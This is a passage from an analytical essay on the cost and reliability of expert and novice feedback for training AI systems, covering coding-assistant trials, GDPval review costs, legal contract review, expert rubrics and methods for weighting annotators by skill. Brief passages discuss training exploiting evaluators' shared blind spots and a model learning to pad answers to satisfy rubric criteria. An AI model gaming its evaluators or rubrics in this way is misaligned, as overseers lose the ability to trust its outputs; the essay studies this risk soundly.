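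This is evidence of shared error because training can more easily exploit a weakness that most evaluators have, such as trusting code that looks well organised, than a random slip that the next evaluator probably won't repeat. But the faults may instead have become harder to find, so that each evaluator guessed more often. In that case, a vote among several evaluators might still help. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether the same wrong programs fooled most of the people who saw them.

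Rewarding only correct results can make a system more accurate without making its answers easier for people to judge. In a second task, question answering, the model gave more correct answers, but the training didn't reward good explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

### Experienced programmers and machine drafts

Trials of coding assistants are the closest evidence on repairing code. They only approximate correction, because programmers decide when to ask for a draft and can discard it, request another or write the code themselves. The programmers' time also includes writing instructions for the assistant and waiting for its response.

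*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 developers in the trial knew their projects very well, having worked on them for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers predicted that the tools would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that they had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools.

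A trial at Google had the opposite result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI features reduced the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI, so the trials don't show that experience always reduces the benefit. Knowing the project may be more important than general experience. Someone who has maintained a program for five years can write a change quickly and will notice when a draft breaks the project's unwritten rules.

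Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. The companies randomly chose who got early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the developer typed. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues usually review before adding them to a shared program), with a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. If they worked the same hours, they spent about 21% less time per change. The results for individual companies are imprecise, with intervals of 2% to 53% at Microsoft, −19% to 55% at Accenture and a still wider range at the manufacturer.

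Only Microsoft provided enough data to group developers by experience. The p-value in the last column is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups' true gains were equal.

| How developers were divided | Gain in lower group | Gain in upper group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | 39% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Job level | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Pull requests before the trial | 33% | 24% | 0.65 |

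The less experienced groups gained more in each case, but none of these differences is significant. The gap between newer and longer-serving staff is significant when the analysis includes everyone who was offered Copilot, but newer staff were also more likely to start using it. Time at the company is also a poor measure of skill, since a programmer with 20 years' experience who joined last month counts as new.

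A larger gain for juniors would not show that they correct drafts well. Less productive developers accepted 25.9% of Copilot's suggestions and more productive ones 24.2%, a small but significant difference. The less productive developers may have needed more help or been less able to spot bad suggestions. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of changes after developers started using Copilot, which is encouraging, but reviewers can also be wrong.

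All three studies involved professionals, so they can't show how a novice would do. Coding tools have also improved so much since these trials that the figures are a poor guide to current speeds. People can believe drafts have saved them time when the drafts have slowed them down, and this is probably the more lasting lesson for designers.

### What tests can replace

Annotators need much less skill to run a program on a test with a known answer than to trace its code. A novice who can't follow a loop can still see that one program gives the right answer and another doesn't. With a complete set of tests, the contractors who had to choose between competition solutions would have needed no programming skill.

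But to find bugs by running code, annotators still have to choose good tests and recognise wrong results. The contractors who looked for planted bugs could run every program, yet they caught fewer bugs than models that could only read the code. The table shows how the three faulty programs described above would pass an obvious test and fail a better one.

| What the program should do | A test that it passes | A test that it fails |
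|---|---|---|
| Find the largest number in a list | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives 5 | −3, −1 gives 0 |
| Make three separate empty lists | It returns three empty lists | An item added to one list appears in all three |
| Open files only inside the folder "/safedir" | It refuses a file in "/etc" | It opens a file in "/safedir-old" |

The third program checks only whether the file's path begins with "/safedir", so it also accepts any other folder whose name starts with those letters. The person writing the tests has to think of this, which takes some knowledge of how attackers work. Experts are therefore still needed to write the tests, as physicians are to write a rubric. Novices can then use the tests on any number of programs.

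Tests can also encourage people to judge less carefully. One such test is compiling, which translates a program into a form the computer can run and exposes some errors. At Accenture, developers with Copilot compiled their code 92% more often, and the share of successful attempts fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have accepted suggestions and then compiled to see whether they worked. This is a reasonable way to find errors that stop a program from compiling, but it doesn't catch a program that compiles and does the wrong thing.

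Other requirements may not appear in any test because nobody stated them. Lister and colleagues told their markers to ignore speed, so a student could find the repeated items in a list by comparing every item with every other. That works well for ten items, but a million items would need about a trillion comparisons. A program can also pass every test and be so badly organised that the next programmer can't safely change it. A novice can choose as well as an expert between a program that passes good tests and one that fails them. When both pass, the choice depends on security, speed and design, where a novice's vote is least reliable.

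## Law and other professions: what experts charge to produce, review and repair

Nobody can test a legal brief or a nursing care plan by running it, as a programmer can with code, so someone who knows the profession has to read it, and that person's time is expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) records how long experts take to produce such work and to judge it. From these times we can work out how much more a demonstration costs than a comparison.

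Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, pharmacists, mechanical engineers and film editors. Their experts had at least four years' experience in the occupation and 14 on average. They chose experts mainly for a record of successful work, but applicants also had to pass an interview and a quiz, and fewer than a tenth got through. Each expert turned a piece of their own work into a request and a finished deliverable. Other experts from the same occupation then compared that deliverable with a language model's, without being told which was which. The averages below cover 220 of the tasks.

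| | Producing a deliverable | Judging a model's deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 404 minutes | 109 minutes |
| Cost | $361 | $86 |

For the price of one demonstration, a designer could buy only about four comparisons. An expert who compares two financial models has to read both, whereas the contractors who compared clips of robots needed three to five seconds per answer. Four comparisons carry at most four bits of information, far less than a whole deliverable. At these prices, comparisons aren't a cheap substitute for expert demonstrations, but they may still be worth buying when a model already writes about as well as the expert, because imitating the expert would then teach it little.

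The study had no novices, so it can't show whether experts' lead is smaller in judging than in producing.

### What an expert's verdict is worth

Two experts who judged the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues counted half an agreement when one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner, so guessing would score 50% or slightly more. Generalist contractors who compared Reddit summaries agreed about as often (72%), though their task was much simpler. Experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from an expert's, so agreement will probably fall as models improve.

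A panel of three experts would remove some of the random error, but it would cost $258, almost three-quarters of the price of another demonstration.

An expert's verdict also combines several qualities. Experts liked Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables especially for their formatting and layout, and GPT-5's for their accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, mostly for formatting faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The experts may have been right to reward this, because a client can't use a slide with the text cut off. But a reward model trained only on their choices couldn't distinguish a win for layout from a win for arithmetic. Patwardhan and colleagues had to read the experts' written justifications to learn why a deliverable won.

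The experts may also have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. An expert's strong opinion of machine-written work could have affected the verdict.

### When a draft saves an expert's time

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the study, says that models can complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It also says that this leaves out the human work of checking and using the results. Patwardhan and colleagues include some of that work. In their simplest arrangement, an expert asks a model for one draft, reviews it, and does the whole task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is:

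T = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the time the model takes, R is the expert's review time, H is the time the expert would need without a model, and w is the proportion of drafts the expert accepts. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as how often experts rated the model's deliverable better than the human one.

The draft saves time if T is less than H. Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives:

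w > (M + R) / H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, so the break-even is (4.5 + 109) / 404, or about 28%. Every draft takes nearly two hours to obtain and review, and a good one saves almost seven hours. The table applies the formula to the four models for which the paper reports speeds.

| Model | Win rate | Expected time | Speed compared with an unaided expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
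| o4-mini | 29.1% | 398 minutes | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 373 minutes | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 writes a draft 90 times faster than an expert, but an expert who uses it finishes only 11% sooner. An expert who uses GPT-4o takes an hour longer per task than without it. The break-even in cost is about 24%, because an average hour of reviewing costs slightly less than an average hour of producing.

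An expert could also keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. The expected time is then (M + R) / w, so the break-even stays at 28%, but the gains and losses grow. The task takes 291 minutes with GPT-5 and over 14 hours with GPT-4o. Patwardhan and colleagues think this method underrates the models, because an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. But it also favors the models by assuming that every new draft has the same chance of success as the first. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed on the rest, asking again would never help and would only add to the expert's reading time.

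### How firm is the break-even?

GDPval's experts reported their own production times, which other experts in the occupation checked for plausibility, while software logged the review times. People can be badly wrong about how long their work takes, as the programmers in METR's trial were. If the experts overstated their production times by a quarter, the true break-even is 35%. It could also be lower, since the average production time for the same 220 tasks is given elsewhere in the paper as 9.5 hours, which would put the break-even at 20%.

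The review times are also an imperfect fit for the formula, which uses the time to review a single draft. The graders read at least two deliverables and explained their choice, so they probably took longer than someone who only had to approve a draft. But they also had an expert's version of the same work, so they may have noticed omissions faster than a lawyer who reviews one draft alone.

Patwardhan and colleagues priced each hour at the median wage for the occupation, which works out at about $54 an hour for production. They acknowledge that this probably understates the market price of people with such strong records. If the true price is double, a demonstration costs $722 and a comparison $172, but the break-even hardly changes because reviewing and producing become more expensive together.

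Another problem is that the calculation multiplies the average win rate by the average production time. Models won most often on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. Suppose the model wins 60% of the time on a one-hour task and 20% of the time on a 12-hour task. The averages are 40% and 6.5 hours, so the formula gives a saving of 2.6 hours per task before subtracting review time. The true figure is 1.5 hours, because the model wins more often on the task with less time to save. The reported gains are therefore probably too high for an expert who uses the model on everything, though one who uses it only where it tends to win could do better.

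### Repairing a draft instead of starting again

The formula's harshest assumption is that an expert who rejects a draft throws all of it away. In practice, an accountant who finds one wrong formula in a spreadsheet corrects the formula. If a repair takes a fraction c of the time needed to do the task from scratch, the expected time becomes:

T = M + R + (1 − w)cH

If c is 0.5, an expert using GPT-5 would finish in 237 minutes instead of 360. Drafts save time if c is below about 0.72, even when the expert has to repair every one.

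GDPval does not measure c, and results from other work vary. Professional linguists needed about 40% less time per word to post-edit than to translate, including time spent reading the draft. The experienced programmers in METR's trial took 19% longer with AI tools. A translator can repair one sentence and leave the next alone, but a wrong assumption at the start of a financial model may make everything after it wrong. I expect c to depend more on whether the faults are local than on how many there are.

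Many of the rejected drafts were usable without repair. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the second expert preferred the model's version. A firm that accepted any usable draft would have to redo at most 18% of all drafts, and the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes. A designer collecting demonstrations for a system to imitate would need a stricter standard.

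About 3% of the lost comparisons, or nearly 2% of all GPT-5's drafts, were catastrophic, for example because the model recommended fraud or gave a dangerous diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't include the cost of such mistakes, because it assumes that the reviewer catches them all. If reviewers missed one in ten, and each one they missed cost $30,000, the expected loss would be about $55 per task, which would cancel the $54 that GPT-5 saves.

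Newer models win far more often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include ties, so they aren't directly comparable with win-only rates, though an expert would reasonably accept a draft as good as their own. If the other times stayed the same, an expert with GPT-5.5 would finish in about 175 minutes, including 109 minutes of review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, lists no GDPval score.

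Even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because somebody still has to read the draft. Further savings have to come from cheaper review, done either by less expensive people or with a method that takes less of the expert's time.

### Contract review by junior and outsourced lawyers

Law firms already give routine review to people who charge less. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse et al., 2024) measured how well this works on ten procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand. The reviewers received a description of the parties and a playbook, which is a list of standards the client wants a contract to meet. For each standard, they decided whether the contract met it and pointed to the relevant clause.

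Senior lawyers set the answer key by majority vote. The other reviewers were junior lawyers and staff at legal process outsourcers, companies that do routine legal work for a lower fee. The hourly rates in the table are calculated from the costs and times. F1 combines precision and recall, as it did for the hospital notes.

| Reviewer | F1 for deciding | F1 for locating the clause | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract | Hourly rate |
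|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyers | — | — | 43 | $76 | $105 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.86 | 0.67 | 56 | $74 | $79 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 201 | $37 | $11 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 0.87 | 0.69 | 5 | $0.25 | — |

The junior lawyers charged a quarter less per hour but took longer, so using one saved a client less than $2 per contract. Outsourced reviewers cost half as much as a senior lawyer and were about as accurate as the juniors, though they needed more than three hours. The sample was only ten contracts, so the small differences in accuracy mean little.

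If a senior lawyer has to check the outsourced review, the saving disappears once the check takes more than about 22 minutes, half the time of a full review. In the study of hospital notes, correcting a non-expert's labels took an expert 72% as long as labelling a note from scratch. If checking a contract review took the same share of the time of a full review, outsourcing would cost the client more than having a senior lawyer do the whole review.

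The junior lawyers were much better at deciding whether a contract met a standard (recall of 0.85) than at finding the clause responsible (0.54). The outsourced reviewers' recall fell less, from 0.82 to 0.67. Deciding resembles a comparison, since the reviewer checks the contract against a stated standard. Correction also requires finding the fault, so these results suggest that juniors would be less useful for repairing contracts than for judging them. The scoring may exaggerate the drop, because several clauses can bear on the same standard and a reviewer who cited a different one from the senior lawyers would lose marks.

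Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy here too. Martin and colleagues measured it with Cronbach's alpha, on which 1 means perfect consistency. The senior lawyers scored 0.72, the juniors 0.77 and the outsourced reviewers 1.00. The outsourced reviewers gave identical answers, perhaps because they had the same training or talked to one another. They all missed the same 18% of issues, so voting couldn't correct the error. The senior lawyers agreed least, but their majority view was the answer key, so some of the other groups' "mistakes" are probably on points that divided the senior lawyers.

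Martin and colleagues, who work for the legal software company Onit, conclude that language models are better than junior lawyers and outsourcers for this work. Their best model was far cheaper than the people but no more accurate. For a designer, the stronger evidence is that people paid $11 an hour performed as well as junior lawyers paid $79. The playbook probably helped them, because someone more experienced had already decided what a good contract should contain. No laypeople took part, so the study doesn't show how far a playbook could help someone with no legal training. The participants also didn't draft or rewrite any clauses.

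### Why experts now write rubrics

A rubric, like the ones physicians wrote for HealthBench, plays the same role for an open question as a playbook does for a contract. The case for using one is largely about cost. To compare one model with the human experts, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks. At $86 each, those 1,980 verdicts would cost about $170,000, and the next model would need a new set. If writing a rubric cost as much as doing the task, the rubric would be cheaper than expert comparisons from the fifth graded answer onwards.

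Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) applied this method to law and finance in *PRBench*. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for language models. The company recruited 182 professionals instead of generalist contractors. The lawyers had a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience. All the professionals passed an internal assessment. Together they wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task.

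Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10. To keep the weights consistent, the expert first chooses one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level. A criterion has to cover a single point and contain everything needed to check it. One finance task is about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock. Its rubric gives 10 points for defining the liquidity ratio correctly, and the criterion includes the formula, so a person who had never heard of the ratio could look for it in an answer. If the criterion were only "a correct definition", the checker would have to know finance.

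An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a tax question has three desirable points, worth 10, 7 and 3, and a penalty of 5 for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. An answer that makes the first and third points but also discusses the irrelevant section scores (10 + 3 − 5) / 20, or 40%.

The wording of a criterion can change the score even when everyone agrees about the answer. If the expert had instead awarded 5 points for leaving the section out, the same answer would score 13 / 25, or 52%. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also use a second formula, which measures where an answer's score falls between the lowest and highest possible scores. This formula gives 52% with either wording.

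### Experts agree on the criteria more than on the answers

After the rubrics were finished, other experts checked every criterion and agreed with 93.9% of them. This is a weaker test than it looks, because a colleague had already written each criterion and others had reviewed it, and the experts only had to say whether it was accurate, relevant and well constructed. Their approval doesn't show that the rubrics were complete. Two lawyers writing rubrics independently for the same question might well have chosen different points, and reviewers in other kinds of work tend to miss omissions.

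Applying the criteria was harder. When two experts graded the same answers on 101 tasks, their kappa was 0.589, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model could grade the answers about as well as a person.

| Grader | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

GDPval's automated grader, which compares whole deliverables, matched experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than experts matched one another. The measures differ, but a model can plausibly check a specific point more reliably than it can judge a whole brief. With a cheap grader, researchers can test far more answers than experts could read. Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models three times each, which required more than a million separate judgements.

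None of the graders was a novice. If a small model can apply the criteria as consistently as an expert, a careful generalist contractor may be able to as well, but this hasn't been tested. A contractor would have the same difficulty as the models if a criterion was ambiguous or wrong.

Like a correction, a rubric shows where an answer goes wrong. On a group of criteria about international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. A designer could respond by collecting more demonstrations from tax lawyers, whereas an overall preference for GPT-5 would not show what to collect. Akyürek and colleagues note that researchers are also using rubrics as rewards in training, so that a model's answers come to meet more of the criteria.

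Training a model on the rubrics would expose their flaws more than testing does. The liquidity rubric gives 10 points for at least three numerical warning signs, and a model could learn to add three numbers to every answer, whether or not they are the right ones for the bank. Padding alone doesn't seem to have earned top scores in the test, since three of the models with the longest answers wrote nearly twice as much as the best models and scored lower. But those models hadn't trained on these criteria. A rubric can also undervalue a good answer that its writer didn't foresee, whereas an expert comparing two answers can recognise an unexpected solution and prefer it.

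## Calculating and learning whom to ask

Expert verdicts are expensive, but using novices instead saves money only if a small enough group of them can match one expert's accuracy. A designer who has tested both groups on pairs with known answers can calculate how many novices that takes.

### How many novices match one expert

Suppose an expert picks the better of two drafts 85% of the time and a novice 65% of the time. If the novices' errors are independent, a majority of three novices is right 71.8% of the time and a majority of eleven is right 85.1% of the time. Eleven novices therefore match one expert, but they save money only if each of their judgements costs less than an eleventh of the expert's. If the expert's judgement costs $86, as it did on average in GDPval, each novice must be paid less than $7.82, or about $4.30 an hour if they take as long as the expert.

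The affordable price falls quickly as the novices get closer to guessing.

| Accuracy of one novice | Novices needed to reach 85% | Highest price per judgement, as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 | 20% |
| 70% | 7 | 14% |
| 65% | 11 | 9% |
| 60% | 27 | 4% |
| 55% | about 107 | 1% |

The most a designer can pay a novice also depends on how accurate the answers need to be. A majority vote of three experts is right about 94% of the time, and matching that takes 25 novices who are each right 65% of the time. The designer can therefore pay each novice up to 12% of an expert's price without spending more than the three experts would cost.

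Now suppose the novices are still right 65% of the time overall, but a fifth of the pairs contain a misleading cue, such as padding that makes the worse letter look more thorough. Only 20% of novices choose the better letter in those pairs, while 76.25% do so in the others, which keeps the average at 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 76.25% = 65%.

| Number of novices voting | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with the misleading cue |
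|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| 11 | 85.1% | 78.1% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

Adding novices makes the vote more accurate on four-fifths of the pairs and less accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy approaches 80% but never matches the expert's, even if the novices work for free. A small pilot would probably not reveal this problem, because with three novices the two columns differ by only one percentage point.

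### Why nobody can take a vote on demonstrations

Voting works for comparisons because everybody chooses between the same two options. If eleven novices each write a discharge letter, they produce eleven different texts, so no letter can win a majority. A designer could have them vote on smaller decisions, such as whether to mention the blood-pressure check, but the majority would leave it out if only three of the eleven knew that the letter needed it. Including everything that anybody mentioned would keep the check, but it would also keep every false statement.

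In longer tasks, people soon face different decisions. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) point out in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that annotators can all label the same image, while demonstrators may never reach the same situation, because each action changes what comes next. Two chess players who open differently play different games, so one player's tenth move can't be counted as a vote on the other's. There may also be several good actions, and averaging them can be worse than choosing any one, as with the robot arm that has to go round a rod.

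A designer can instead collect many demonstrations and keep the best. If each novice has a 20% chance of writing a good letter, there is a 91% chance that at least one of eleven letters is good. But somebody has to find it, so the designer still needs people to compare the letters.

Corrections are easier to pool because everyone starts from the same draft, so the designer can count how many people changed each sentence. But if the designer requires a majority for each change, they will still reject a necessary repair that only two of the eleven people noticed.

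### A separate β for each person and request

The percentages above treat all unaffected pairs as equally hard. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, the chance of picking the better draft rises with both the difference in quality and β, the person's reliability, so closer pairs are harder. In a mixed group of annotators, each person needs a separate β for each kind of request, because the same doctor may compare letters more reliably than she writes them. If two drafts differ by one unit of quality, a novice who is right 65% of the time has a β of 0.62 and an expert who is right 85% of the time has a β of 1.73. If the drafts are half as far apart in quality, the novice is right 58% of the time and the expert 70%, and it still takes about a dozen novices to match the expert.

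The values of β also determine how much weight each answer should get when novices and experts judge the same pair. Under the formula, the expert's answer should count 1.73 / 0.62 = 2.8 times as much as a novice's, so if three novices all disagree with her, their combined answers slightly outweigh hers. It still takes eleven novices to replace her because novices often disagree with one another, and their answers then cancel.

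In these terms, the argument for asking novices to compare is that the ratio of the expert's β to the novice's is smaller for comparing than for writing.

### Measuring the noise before choosing

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured how noisy people's answers are when they give numbers and when they compare pairs. They recruited 100 crowdworkers for each of seven tasks, such as estimating distances between cities, and randomly assigned each person to one kind of answer. They then converted the numbers into comparisons. For distances, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, as were 46% of those implied by the estimates. For finding spelling mistakes in paragraphs, the error rates were much closer, at 40% and 46%.

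Fewer errors per answer did not always give better final estimates, because a numerical answer carries more information than a comparison. Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five workers at a time and measured the squared distance between the resulting estimate and the truth. For city distances, comparisons gave about half the error of numerical answers (0.168 versus 0.330). For spelling, the errors were almost equal (0.358 versus 0.350).

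They also proved a general result about such estimates. If people spread n answers evenly over d items, the average squared error in an item's score is roughly:

d·σ² / n

σ² is the variance of the noise in one answer. The same relation holds whether people give numbers or comparisons, apart from constants that depend partly on how far apart the items are. Halving the noise variance therefore helps as much as doubling the number of answers, and the better kind of request doesn't depend on how many items or answers there are. Shah and colleagues advise designers to try both kinds of request on a few items with known answers, and to choose comparisons if the noise in them is low enough.

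Applying this result to expertise is an inference, because the study didn't separate workers by skill. A later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), names differing expertise as a source of noise but still assumes one known σ for everybody. In the logistic version of the model, σ is 1/β. If the result carries over, a novice with half an expert's β has four times the noise variance, so it takes about four of the novice's answers to match one of the expert's. A designer could then multiply each group's noise variance by its price per answer and hire the group with the lower product. This rule is rough and covers only random error.

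The error also depends on which pairs annotators compare. Suppose they compare letters within two separate groups, and only one pair links a letter in one group to a letter in the other. In the 2014 analysis, the bound on the total error then grows with the cube of the number of letters, but only with the square if they compare every letter with every other. A hospital that gave surgical letters only to surgeons and psychiatric letters only to psychiatrists would therefore learn little about how the two sets compare.

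### Teachers who specialise

Daniels-Koch and Freedman studied such specialists by simulating four teachers. Each teacher's β is highest in one area and falls as the attempts move away from it. A learning program then used the teachers' comparisons for two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

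| How the program chose teachers and pairs | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, pairs with uncertain rewards | 396 (338) | 259 (186) |
| Most reliable teacher, pairs with uncertain rewards | 756 (334) | 890 (95) |
| Most reliable teacher, similar pairs | 580 (262) | 950 (21) |
| Most reliable teacher, similar pairs with uncertain rewards | 794 (196) | 939 (71) |

Sending each pair to the best teacher more than tripled the reward for walking and nearly doubled it for balancing, although the balancing results varied widely between runs.

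Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried similar pairs because no teacher is reliable when the two attempts fall in different areas. If one letter has a faulty medication list and the other a faulty exercise plan, a pharmacist and a physiotherapist can each judge only half of the comparison. Similar pairs avoid this problem but can be uninformative. They leave out comparisons that link the specialties, and Shah and colleagues' result shows that those comparisons are valuable. A hospital would probably need some general physicians to compare letters across specialties, even if they were less reliable within each one.

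The program had access to every teacher's β for every pair. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this isn't feasible with people, whose skill the program can't observe.

### When a less reliable teacher tells more

Choosing the most reliable teacher isn't always best. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, choose the teacher whose answer should improve the system's estimate most:

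1. The system draws two items at random.
2. For each teacher, it calculates how far its estimate of quality would probably be from the truth after hearing that teacher's answer.
3. It asks the teacher with the lowest expected error.
4. It updates its estimate using the answer and the teacher's β, then starts again.

An unreliable teacher can be the best one to ask at step 2 because its mistakes show how close two items are. A teacher with a β of 50 almost always chooses the better item, whether it is better by 0.1 units or by 2. A teacher with a β of 1 chooses it 52% of the time when the difference is 0.1 and 88% of the time when it is 2, so repeated answers show the size of the difference.

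In simulations with 21 teachers whose β ranged from 0 to 4, this method learned more accurately than always asking the most reliable teacher. It started with reliable teachers, who quickly showed which features were good, then moved to less reliable ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

Barnett and colleagues assume that each β is known and that all mistakes follow the formula. They note that the formula leaves out systematic biases, so the system would wrongly treat a shared preference for long letters as a difference in quality.

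### Paying for advice only when it helps

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds prices and lets the system decide whether to ask anyone at all. In the main example, the system recommends conferences to a student who values application papers at 8 points, benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, averaging 6.6 points per paper. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, averaging 5.6.

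The system doesn't know these values and has to ask professors which kind of paper is better. Knowing the order isn't enough, because if application papers were worth 6 points instead of 8, the order would be the same but the second conference would be better, by 5.2 to 5.0.

At each step, the system does the following:

1. It keeps a probability for each possible set of paper values and conference programmes.
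2. It simulates what could follow from recommending each conference or asking each professor, including the cost of asking.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards slightly less.
4. It updates its probabilities after seeing a paper or an answer, and plans again.

Freedman and colleagues ran this method on 20 such problems, 25 times each, for 1,000 steps. It earned more than systems that asked questions on a fixed schedule and then stopped, and it estimated the paper values more accurately. It also did much better when it could choose which professor to ask than when it was assigned one at random.

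These comparisons were easy to win. One professor guessed, one had a β of 0.01 and one had a β of 50, and all three charged nothing. The systems with a fixed schedule learned only from the professor with a β of 0.01, who prefers an application paper to a theory paper just 51.7% of the time.

Freedman and colleagues say that this professor can sometimes be more informative than the nearly perfect one, but with these numbers the advantage is tiny. It would take about 40,000 of his comparisons between application and benchmark papers to tell a value of 8 from a value of 6. A professor with a β of 0.5 would need to make about 20. So moderately reliable people may be useful for measuring the size of a difference, but people who are close to guessing are not.

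In a second example, the "teachers" are tests for COVID-19 in a simulated vaccine trial. A symptom survey costs $1.20 (β = 0.36), an antigen test $42 (β = 1.32), and a laboratory test $62 (β = 2.54). The method identified the best vaccine with fewer tests than the fixed schedules. A system that never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial but did not learn which vaccine was best.

The vaccine example needs values of β, and Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate them. If P is the chance that a teacher picks the worse item of a pair, then for items one unit apart:

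β = ln(1/P − 1)

A novice who picks the worse letter 35% of the time gets a β of 0.62, as before. To calculate this, somebody has to know which letter is worse. All teachers also have to judge the same pair, or their estimates won't be on a common scale. The calculation also requires many independent answers from each teacher. A program can judge the same pair a hundred times, but a person will remember her earlier answers, so a designer would have to give people many pairs of similar difficulty.

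### Estimating skill from agreement alone

If errors are independent, a designer can estimate skill without any known answers. Suppose that two people are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives their agreement rate a:

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Suppose an expert is right 85% of the time and two novices are each right 65% of the time. The expert should agree with each novice on 60.5% of answers, and the novices should agree with each other on 54.5%. The designer can calculate all three accuracies from these three agreement rates, and can identify the expert because each novice agrees with her more than with the other novice. This requires assuming that most of the annotators do better than guessing, because the rates would be the same if everyone gave the opposite answer.

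This calculation fails when the misleading cue is present. The novices still agree with the expert on 60.5% of pairs, but they now agree with each other on 64.6%.

| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with the misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85% | 85% | 69% |
| Each novice | 65% | 65% | 77% |

The designer would conclude that the novices are better than the expert and give their votes more weight. Collecting more answers would make the wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

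Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method also relies on agreement. It estimates the correct answers, uses them to estimate each person's error rates, uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, note that such methods need several people to answer each question. The methods therefore don't help a designer who collects one answer per question to save money.

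### Demonstrators of unknown skill

Beliaev and colleagues estimate skill from demonstrations, which rarely overlap. Their method assumes that there is one good way of acting in each situation, possibly including several good actions, and that a less skilled person follows it with random noise. When there are K possible actions, the chance that a person takes a particular one is:

ρ × (chance under the good policy) + (1 − ρ) / K

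A demonstrator's skill, ρ, ranges from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (perfect). For a robot's continuous movements, a lower ρ instead means a wider spread of actions around the good one. The method adjusts the policy and every demonstrator's ρ together to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible.

Suppose there are four possible actions and a demonstrator takes one to which the current policy gives a 1% chance. If her ρ is 0.3, noise is a good explanation for the action. If her ρ is 0.9, noise is a less plausible explanation, so the action has about 16 times as much influence on the policy.

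Beliaev and colleagues tested this on Mandlekar and colleagues' demonstrations of fitting a nut over a rod.

| Who gave the demonstrations | Success of cloning with memory | Success when the method also estimates skill |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair | 39% | 47% |
| Adequate pair | 45% | 53% |
| Experienced pair | 66% | 73% |
| All six people | 78% | 78% |

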